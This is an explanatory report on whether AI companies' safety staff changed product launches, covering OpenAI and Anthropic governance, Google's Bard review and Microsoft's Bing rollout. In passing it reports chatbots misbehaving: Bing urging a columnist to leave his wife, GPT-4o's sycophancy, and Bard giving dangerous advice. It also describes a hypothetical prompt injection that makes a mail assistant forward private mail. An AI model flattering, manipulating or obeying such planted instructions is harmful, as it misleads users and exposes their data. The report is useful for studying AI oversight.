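# Have AI Safety Staff Changed Product Launches? The Documented Episodes

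## What does it mean for a staff concern to change a launch?

Companies that build AI models employ people whose job includes judging whether a model or product could cause harm. These safety staff include policy staff, responsible-AI reviewers and expert testers of model behaviour. Since the first chatbots, some of them have warned that a particular product was not ready, and some of these warnings have become public through news reports, resignations, lawsuits and the companies' own statements. The companies released some of those products anyway and postponed, cut back or abandoned others.

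The timing of a release is not enough to prove whether a warning worked. A company may postpone a product because it lacks server capacity, or release one on time after quietly fixing problems the testers found. To tell such cases apart, an outsider needs to know roughly how a launch works and who has the authority to stop one.

A launch means making a model, a model update or a product feature available to users outside the company. Limited previews and trials on a small share of users also count.

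### From training to release

A chatbot's model begins as a base model, which developers train to predict text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The result is a candidate for release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a company's own description of what happens to a candidate next. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly these steps:

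1. Offline evaluations. Staff run the model on fixed sets of prompts that cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, before any user sees it. Safety staff have their say here mostly by choosing what to measure, since a fault that nobody wrote a test for will not appear in the scores.
2. Safety evaluations and red teaming. Staff check the model against the company's safety standards. For the most capable models, people inside and outside the company also attack it on purpose to find out what it can be made to do, which is red teaming.
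3. Expert testing. Experienced employees talk with the model at length and report how it behaves. OpenAI's informal name for this is a "vibe check". What comes out is a judgement, sometimes no more than a feeling that something is off.
4. An A/B test. A small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings and usage. Real users now have the model, so a reviewer who first hears of it at this point is already late.
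5. The decision. Managers weigh all of this and release the model, hold it or send it back for changes.

Only some of these results could stop a release. Under OpenAI's rules, someone had to resolve any problem found by a launch-blocking test before release, and these tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. The expert testers could not block a launch. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts, and only afterward promised to let qualitative findings like the experts' block a launch.

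A model also does real work for a long time before it launches. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Only external deployment is a launch. A pause in training may delay a launch, but it is a different decision, often made by different people.

### Advice and the power to block

At OpenAI, the people who review the most serious risks advise the leaders who decide on launches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under this policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's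 participation; in the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board of directors can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2024) had already described a group that recommends, leaders who decide and a board that oversees.

The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose extra ones or different conditions of release. Its listed options don't include recommending that a model never be released. The framework forbids deploying a model above its "High" capability threshold without sufficient safeguards, so a negative finding means the model cannot be released yet, or not under the proposed conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, similarly bars deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable. It refers to the same appendix of the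 older policy for details of who decides.

Much of what safety staff worry about never reaches this group. The Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm, by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A tester who thinks a chatbot flatters its users too much has to persuade a product manager instead.

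Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, comes closer to giving an employee a veto. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in February 2026, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments and the resulting deployment plans. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions. Read literally, that means a launch within the policy's scope needs both of them to approve it. If the case for launching relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors, must also approve the risk report. Anthropic (2026) has since authorised the trust to request outside reviews of those reports.

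Press accounts do not always distinguish advice from authority. According to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the final say over new model releases. The written framework, however, lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them. Both descriptions may be true in a sense, but a committee that must approve a launch beforehand has much more control than one that can step in only afterwards.

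OpenAI's clearest written powers to stop work concern training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The following month OpenAI published guidelines for training runs. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that under these guidelines each of several senior leaders, including the head of safety, should be able to veto a run. Neither rule gives anyone a veto over a launch. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so its rules for launches may also change.

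Executives described as having "overruled" safety staff may have broken no rule if the staff could only advise, though they may still have made a bad decision.

### Complaints, objections and outcomes

A process complaint is a complaint that someone rushed or skipped testing or review, whether or not the person complaining thinks the product is unsafe. For example, a company might give a tester three days instead of the usual three weeks to examine an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. If she writes to her manager that this is too short, she is making a process complaint, even if she has found nothing wrong and does not ask for a later launch date.

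Her colleague discovers that a stranger can send the user a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward private mail. He advises the company to hold the launch until engineers fix this. His advice is a release objection, which means advice to stop, delay or alter a particular launch. If the tester had written that the launch should wait until she had finished, her message would have been both.

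Reports often confuse complaints about process with complaints about the product. "Staff said the testing was rushed" becomes "staff said the product was unsafe" after a couple of retellings. Companies' formal channels are also better suited to complaints about process. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy both let employees report violations of the policy, and Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and updates its board on them every quarter. But an employee who thinks a product is a bad idea even though everyone followed the rules has no violation to report.

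What then happens to the launch falls under one of five headings:

- Dropped: the company abandons the product before release.
- Delayed: the product comes out later than the company had planned.
- Narrowed: the product comes out with fewer features, for fewer users or with added safeguards.
- Released unchanged: the launch goes ahead as planned.
- Reversed after release: the company withdraws what it has launched, often through a rollback, which restores an earlier version.

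One launch can fall into several of these categories. The mail assistant might come out a month late and without the ability to forward messages, which makes it both delayed and narrowed. The comparison is always with the plan as it stood when someone raised the concern. Starting with a thousand users does not count as narrowing if the company had already planned to do so. When a product is "released unchanged", executives may still have listened to the objection and disagreed with it, and they may have been right.

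### When a concern counts as the cause

A concern changed a launch if the launch would have gone differently without it. Nobody can rerun the decision, so we have to judge the claim by four conditions that outsiders can sometimes check. Suppose the company planned to release the mail assistant on 1 March but released it on 1 April.

The colleague must have raised his finding before the managers moved the date, because a warning that came after the decision cannot have caused it. People who tell the story years later easily get the order wrong.

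The managers who moved the date must also have known of the finding. A concern that stayed in a team chat did not influence their decision. This condition is often the hardest to establish, because it requires a document or a witness from the level where the decision was made.

The company must then have changed its plan. This requires a real earlier plan, and a rumoured date is not enough. Many supposed delays are doubtful simply because the company never committed to the date it supposedly missed.

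Finally, no other cause can explain the change as well as the concern does. The software may have kept crashing, a regulator may have asked for a briefing, or investors may have wanted the launch to fall after a share sale. Competition usually pushes companies to launch sooner, which can hide a concern's real influence. If the colleague wins a month for repairs and managers then give up two weeks of it because a competitor has launched, outsiders see only a short delay.

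The most useful clue is whether the change fits the objection. If the April version has a new filter against hidden instructions, the colleague's finding explains the month's delay better than a server shortage does, because a shortage would not have produced a filter. His finding explains very little if the April version is identical to the one he tested.

Sometimes either of two causes would have delayed a launch on its own. For example, a safety objection might lead engineers to spend a month adding a filter, when the servers would not have been ready for a month anyway. In that case the objection changed what the company released but perhaps not when. If public evidence doesn't favour one cause of a delay over another, the cause is unknown, and the delay should not count as a success for safety staff or as evidence that they have no influence.

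The test is strict and will miss influence that leaves no evidence, such as a product that managers never proposed because they knew the reviewers would object.

### Ranking the evidence

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). This standard works well for the outcome of a launch, since release dates and features are public, but badly for the reasons behind it, which people discuss in meetings and internal messages. Even the outside assessors OpenAI invited in November 2026 see little of these discussions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that none of them had access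 to the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Outsiders therefore depend on what someone chooses or is forced to disclose about the reasons, and some disclosures deserve more trust than others.

Sworn testimony and internal documents from court cases rank first as evidence. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can ask follow-up questions. Emails from the week of the decision are better still, because they show what people knew before anyone had an account of events to defend. But lawyers choose which emails to present, and witnesses answer only what they are asked. Memory also fades, so a confident answer about a meeting three years earlier may be mistaken.

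A company's own account comes next, because the company knows who decided, when, and on what evidence. Its account is strongest when it is embarrassing, as when OpenAI wrote that launching the GPT-4o update "was the wrong call". "We delayed this for safety" is easy to say and sounds better than "it was not finished", so a flattering claim like that is much weaker evidence and deserves less trust than a named insider who contradicts it. Companies also retell their history. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in a new account of how it had launched its GPT-2 model in 2019.

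Named insiders put their reputations behind what they say, and others can question them. They are good witnesses to what they saw, wrote and heard, but less reliable about executives' motives in meetings they did not attend. Many also speak only after a falling-out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They reported that employees had been able to disagree openly but that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Few people were better placed to know this, but they were also parties to a dispute over their own dismissal.

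Anonymous sources in established news outlets rank below them. They are often the only way an objection becomes public, and a careful reporter will know who the source is and look for a second one. But readers cannot tell whether "a person familiar with the matter" ran the tests or heard about them secondhand. News reports and company denials can also contradict each other, leaving outsiders little evidence to decide which is right. In one case described in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

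Untested allegations in lawsuits come last, although they can look like the court documents at the top of the ranking. A complaint presents the plaintiff's case, and lawyers write it to win. It may give detailed dates, names and quotations, some of which may come from real documents, but the defendant has not yet answered and no witness has sworn to it. A complaint is mainly useful as a lead. If it describes a meeting at which an executive cut short a safety review, the next step is to look for an email or deposition that confirms it.

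## Did Google's and Microsoft's reviewers affect the first chatbots?

Google had a working chatbot more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public. In March 2023, Google's executives released a successor, Bard, although two of the company's reviewers had advised against it. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine six weeks earlier, after its ethicists had warned about the technology in spring 2022. Almost everything known about these decisions comes from news reports, many based on anonymous employees, and from the companies' posts and replies.

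### Why Google held back Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube. It first became public in 2020, when Google researchers published a paper on the system, then called Meena. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said De Freitas's team wanted to release it, if only in the limited way OpenAI had released GPT-2. He said Google's leaders refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons. Three people with knowledge of the process also told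 the New York Times that Google thought Meena too risky, according to an April 2023 report that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

This is fairly good evidence that safety was among the reasons, but much weaker evidence that safety reviewers influenced the decision. Neither newspaper identified a reviewer who advised against Meena, and executives can apply or cite a safety principle even if nobody on the safety staff persuaded them to.

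Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in December 2020, doubted that people in her position had much influence. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. She thought Google was slow because it had too little to gain commercially from risking its reputation. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google's cloud business and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Insurance Journal reprinted that investigation as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google responded in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that it had run a comprehensive review process since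 2018 and had completed hundreds of reviews.

De Freitas's team meanwhile gave Meena more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) reported that a larger model conversed better but improved less on safety and factual accuracy, the faults Google's leaders had cited. The developers made more progress on both by fine-tuning the model on labelled examples and letting it consult outside sources.

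Google then gave people access to LaMDA gradually. At its developer conference in May 2022, it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app it would invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers to use, as Quartz reported. In August it began giving consumers a limited version.

In one account from this period, an employee's concern did stop a release. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the May 2022 conference but decided against it after his conclusion that the model was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with LaMDA. If he is right, his concern changed a launch even though Google thought it had no merit. But he is the only source for this, and he is describing his own influence. Google also announced the invitation-only app at that conference, so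 if it dropped anything, it was a wider release.

Google also had strong commercial reasons to wait. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. Employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because users had goaded it into praising Hitler. The technology may not have been good enough either. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said Google had hesitated because it did not think it was "really ready for a product yet", Futurism reported.

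Most of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's release, when Google had to account for being late, but at least one senior manager had already given safety as a reason. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's research vice president Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible, at that stage, to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

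Still, Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's success, even though chatbots continued to make things up. The company told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for release and that, because of the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect. The safety concern seems to have been enough to hold back a chatbot only while Google had little to gain by releasing one.

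If Nemade's account is right, Google's leaders knew of the safety concern and gave it as their reason for refusing, so Meena meets the first two conditions for saying that a concern changed a launch. It does not clearly meet the other two, because Google had no plan to release Meena, only a proposal from the team that built it, and fear for the company's reputation and advertising explains the refusal about as well. The reviewers' contribution is unknown.

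### From "code red" to a launch date

Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022. Shortly before Christmas, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives who were about to meet to discuss the safety of Google's products.

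Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the AI principles, Responsible Innovation, attended a meeting at which Walker addressed the council. She described it to her staff in a recording that the Times later reviewed. Walker had told the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, she said, and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. By her account, they were no longer discussing whether to release a chatbot, only how to do it. The recording is better evidence than most in this case because Gennai was talking to colleagues rather than to a journalist.

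Gennai also called her own group together that month. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. She told the reviewers that engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety, but might not need 99 percent on "fairness", Google's word for reducing bias. She said "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch. The size of this concession is hard to judge without knowing how Google calculated the scores. But she made the remark about three months before her reviewers submitted their evaluation of Bard, so their own director had already suggested relaxing a standard they would use to judge it.

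Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023. He called it an "experimental" service, opened it to selected testers and promised wider access "in the coming weeks" (Pichai 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*), so any delay after that would have been public.

Employees objected anyway. One wrote in an internal message group that February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong, but viewers did not necessarily oppose the launch. Bloomberg did not report the writer's job, so the warning may not have come from safety staff. It is also not known whether any of the executives who decided on the launch read it.

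Google also asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone seriously injured or killed.

### The Bard risk evaluation

In March two reviewers from Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation, which recommended blocking Bard's release. They believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

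Gennai gave a different account of the edits, telling the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She also denied that the decision was hers alone. In statements to Bloomberg and Business Insider (*Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023), she said she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. Those leaders chose "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

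She accepts that she changed the document, and she could hardly say the reviewers had no business advising on the launch unless they had done so. The disagreement is over whether her version made Bard look more or less dangerous. Both sides could be partly right, because a document can list more risks but describe them as less serious. Someone would have to publish both versions to settle it.

A former senior Google employee gave a similar account a year later in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, saying that the reviewers had called Bard unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses and sent the product to leadership. The former employee also rejected, in crude terms, Gennai's explanation that previews did not normally go through the same review steps. Google replied that these were old claims from one former employee and misrepresented how it launches products. The source was anonymous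 and may have been one of the people who spoke to the newspapers in 2023, so the account adds little corroboration.

The second condition is that the people deciding knew of the concern, so it matters who made the decision. If Gennai is right about the procedure, the senior leaders had a list of Bard's risks but may never have learned that the two people who had examined those risks wanted to stop the launch. A reviewer doesn't even have the power to advise the decision-makers if a manager can remove the recommendation before it reaches them.

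The third condition is easier to judge. Pichai had promised Bard within weeks, and it came out six weeks after his announcement. No public evidence suggests that the March evaluation delayed the release.

### Was the "experiment" a concession?

Google said that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the reviewers failed to stop the launch but helped limit it, so it belongs under "narrowed".

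Pichai had used the word "experimental" on 6 February, so the label cannot have been a response to the March evaluation. It probably dates from even earlier, since employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided by around December that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. The label also undermined the reviewers. Gennai gave it as the reason they should not have made a recommendation, and Google had lowered its bar for releasing experimental tools to smaller groups.

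Google limited access to Bard, but only loosely. At first, only people in the United States and Britain could sign up, and they had to join a waiting list. The programmer Simon Willison and others he talked to got through it within a few hours (Willison, *Google Bard is now live*, 2023). Google limited the number of questions in a single chat, but users could start as many chats as they liked, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google starts opening access to its Bard chatbot* (2023).

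The reviewers had worried about false and dangerous statements, and some of Bard's safeguards addressed that worry better than others. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), published on launch day, described a pop-up warning that Bard would not always be right and a "Google it" button that let users check its answers against ordinary search results. Both deal with false statements, if only by asking users to be careful. The cap on long chats does not address the reviewers' worry, since a chatbot can give fatal diving advice in its first reply. Hsiao and Collins said the cap was meant to keep conversations helpful and on topic. Microsoft had imposed a similar cap on Bing a month earlier, for much the same reason, after a great deal of bad publicity, and Google may well have learned from that rather than from its own reviewers.

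The reviewers' colleagues may have had more influence earlier. In early 2023 Google circulated about 20 policy priorities for Bard, written by its Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams. One employee called them "reasonably clear and relatively robust", while others thought the scoring was largely for show. If those rules shaped the filters that Bard launched with, safety staff did change the product, though through the rules rather than the advice reported in the news. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had run sufficient checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

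Based on the public evidence, Google did not change Bard in response to the March recommendation before releasing it. The earlier debates may have narrowed the product, but the only direct evidence is Google's own statement, which is flattering to Google and does not identify any feature the company planned and then removed.

Gennai later left her post, and Google moved about 90 percent of her team into its trust and safety division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

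### Microsoft's warnings before Bing

Microsoft's ethicists raised their concerns much earlier in the process. In the spring of 2022, they and other employees wrote in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society. That summer, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it.

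The documents contained warnings about a technology, and the Times did not report any request in them to hold back a particular release. Some of the ethics experts came closer to objecting to a release. They argued that a search engine was an especially bad place for a chatbot that sometimes stated falsehoods, according to one person with direct knowledge of the conversations. Three people involved in the work also said the experts could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used to build its systems, which is a complaint about process. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people had access to the training data and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

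In October Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings, where they could raise concerns directly with the people building the chatbot. It is not known how far up the company those concerns were passed. In March 2023, a month after Bing's launch, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote an often-quoted email calling it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. Because he sent it after the launch, the email is evidence of the mood at Microsoft but not of why the launch went ahead.

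OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model powered the new Bing, also warned Microsoft. Early in 2023 it cautioned against rushing to build GPT-4 into the search engine without training it further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, wrote in its account of the same report that one of OpenAI's main worries was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged replies. This prediction was much more specific than the ethicists', and it proved accurate. But the Journal published it in June, after Bing's behaviour was widely known, and sources are more likely to remember a warning that came true.

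Most people first encountered the chatbot on 7 February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing as a preview (Microsoft, 2023), though the company had already tried GPT-4 on some users in India. Within days, the chatbot told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Fortune, 2023), argued with users, and urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Roose wrote that he could not sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire.

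Microsoft found that the trouble tended to come in conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or let users provoke it. People were chatting with Bing for entertainment, which the company said it "didn't fully envision" (Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week). Bing had launched with no limit on chat length, but within two weeks Microsoft capped it at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, and said most users found their answer within five. It soon raised the cap to 10 per session and 120 per day, and then to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

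Users and journalists prompted the cap, which narrowed the product after release. It does not match the ethicists' warnings about disinformation and wrong answers, which a chatbot can produce as easily in five exchanges as in fifty. It matches OpenAI's warning about bizarre replies much better, but Microsoft acted on that problem only after the public had seen it.

There is a stronger case that the ethicists influenced one feature the chatbot had from the start. Crampton said Microsoft linked the chatbot to Bing's search results to make it more accurate, and the ethicists had complained about inaccuracy. A company putting a chatbot into a search engine would probably have done that anyway. The early warnings meet the condition on timing, and the Bing team could have known of them, but nobody has pointed to an earlier plan that Microsoft changed in response.

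Microsoft argued that it had to learn from real users, and in a post that May it called real-world testing "critical to our success" (Microsoft, 2023). Some faults do only appear with real users, but Microsoft's own testers could have held a conversation of 15 questions. Nadella also said that Microsoft had not released the chatbot on the first day he saw it because it first had to "build a safety harness". He may be right that safety work took time, but we can't credit anyone with delaying the launch without knowing what date Microsoft had planned before that work.

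## Did OpenAI's safety board control releases in 2022 and 2023?

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board while Microsoft was building the new Bing. The board examined powerful models before the public used them. According to Microsoft's paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023), the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", for example in a Microsoft product. The review covered the model's capabilities and a file in which staff recorded the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then checked the finished product separately. By the time of the summit, GPT-4 and several other models had gone through the joint review.

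OpenAI also had a board of directors, which was separate from the safety board. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they could fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. But they did not review models, and they relied largely on Altman to tell them whether the safety board had approved something.

The directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees rebelled, Microsoft and other backers pressed for his return, and he was reinstated within days. Specific examples of what the directors meant emerged later, mostly from three sources. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published a book about OpenAI in 2025. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had interviewed more than 100 people and read internal memos, according to IBTimes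 UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). That same month, former directors and executives testified under oath when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to trial. Three of the examples concern the safety board.

### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who did not know they were using an unreleased model. The safety board had not cleared the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises the New Yorker investigation. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to review this kind of downstream deployment first.

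Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and an OpenAI director since 2018, learned of it when an employee stopped her on her way out of a board meeting and asked whether she had heard about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi quotes this account from the New Yorker in *OpenAI #16*, including a remark by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher: "It just was kind of completely ignored." The Wall Street Journal had already reported much the same story, summarised by Windows Central, in which an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a meeting that Altman had attended.

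In February 2023, when Bing's chatbot was alarming its first American users, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". The spokesperson did not say which model the Indian users had by 2022, though the statement may be true of how the testing began. Later, when the New York Times asked about GPT-4, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not involved it. Microsoft afterwards confirmed that they had. A company is unlikely to retract a denial to admit something embarrassing that never happened, so the test is the best-established fact in the three episodes.

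OpenAI's part in the test is harder to work out. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and that its partner Microsoft went ahead anyway. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not learn of the test at the time. If so, Altman could not have told the directors about it then, which matters for the accusation against him. But the employee who approached McCauley already had a name for the incident, and Hilton remembers people ignoring it, so people inside OpenAI clearly knew about it. The accounts that blame Altman assume that he knew too.

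The harm the test did is also hard to measure. Early testers reported problems with the chatbot, which Microsoft called Sydney internally, before Americans discovered them. A review held before the test could not have used those reports, but a safety board that followed the test from the start could have asked to see them before Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Missing that chance was probably the most practical consequence of skipping the review. thezvi argues that the test also had permanent effects, because it put the idea of Sydney into the data that developers use to train models. Those effects are hard to separate from those of later events, since Sydney's conversations with journalists were all over the internet within months and would have ended up in training data anyway.

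Even if none of the Indian users were harmed, Microsoft had shown that it could give the public access to OpenAI's most advanced model without the board's consent. OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and only an agreement required Microsoft to wait for a review. There is no sign that Microsoft faced any penalty for breaking it.

### Features the safety board had not approved

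The second episode began in late 2022, when Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved certain features of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, says he told them the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the documents and learned that the safety board had approved only one of the three. Farrow, in a version he posted the day the New Yorker article came out, described the features without approval as "the most controversial" ones.

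The two versions are compatible, because the two enhancements that lacked approval could easily have been the two that people argued about most. But they should not count as independent confirmation, because both probably come from Toner and the directors she worked with.

Toner's account is stronger than most recollections of a meeting because she checked a claim against paperwork. If she is wrong about what the safety board had approved, OpenAI could show it by publishing the file. There is less evidence of what Altman told the directors. He might have heard that one feature had passed and carelessly reported that all three had. That would be much less serious than lying, but the directors would have been just as misinformed about approvals they needed him to report accurately.

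The phrase "not approved" is also ambiguous. The safety board might have reviewed the two features and refused them, or it might not have reviewed them yet. A refusal would be notable as the only sign in these three stories that the board used its own judgement to hold something back. Its effect on the launch would still depend on whether GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with those features, without them, or with them after the board had changed its mind. The public argument has been about Altman's honesty, and the effect on the launch, if any, is unknown.

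Toner had another reason to ask for documents that winter. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in an interview reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Shivon Zilis, another director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In these remarks, both women objected that the board had not been told about the release, and neither said that ChatGPT was unsafe.

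### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. Mira Murati was then the company's chief technology officer. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

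Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. She testified that what he told her and what Altman had told her "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). According to AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

A day later, however, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended before the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on how nonprofits should behave. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra, a local Californian news site, reported the exchange.

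The second part of Molo's claim is recognisably Murati's story. That is the best reason to think she was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, since Dupré, AI Directory and Shopifreaks refer only to a new model. The first part of his claim contradicts her, because if the model went to the safety board at her insistence, Altman did not release it without a review.

Murati is the better source on this point because she was testifying under oath about something she had done herself. Molo was asking Schizer, an expert witness, what a scenario would mean if Molo could prove it. Schizer did not know whether a review took place and did not claim to. A lawyer can put such a premise to a witness in good faith and still be wrong, and a reader who saw only Schizer's indignant answer might mistake the premise for an established fact.

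The matter remains open for two reasons. The claim that Murati sent the model to the board has weaker support than her quoted words about Kwon and Altman, because it rests on AI Directory's short summary of her deposition. Both versions could also be true in a way, if the model reached the safety board only after OpenAI had released it. The date of the review, which should be in the safety board's records, would settle that.

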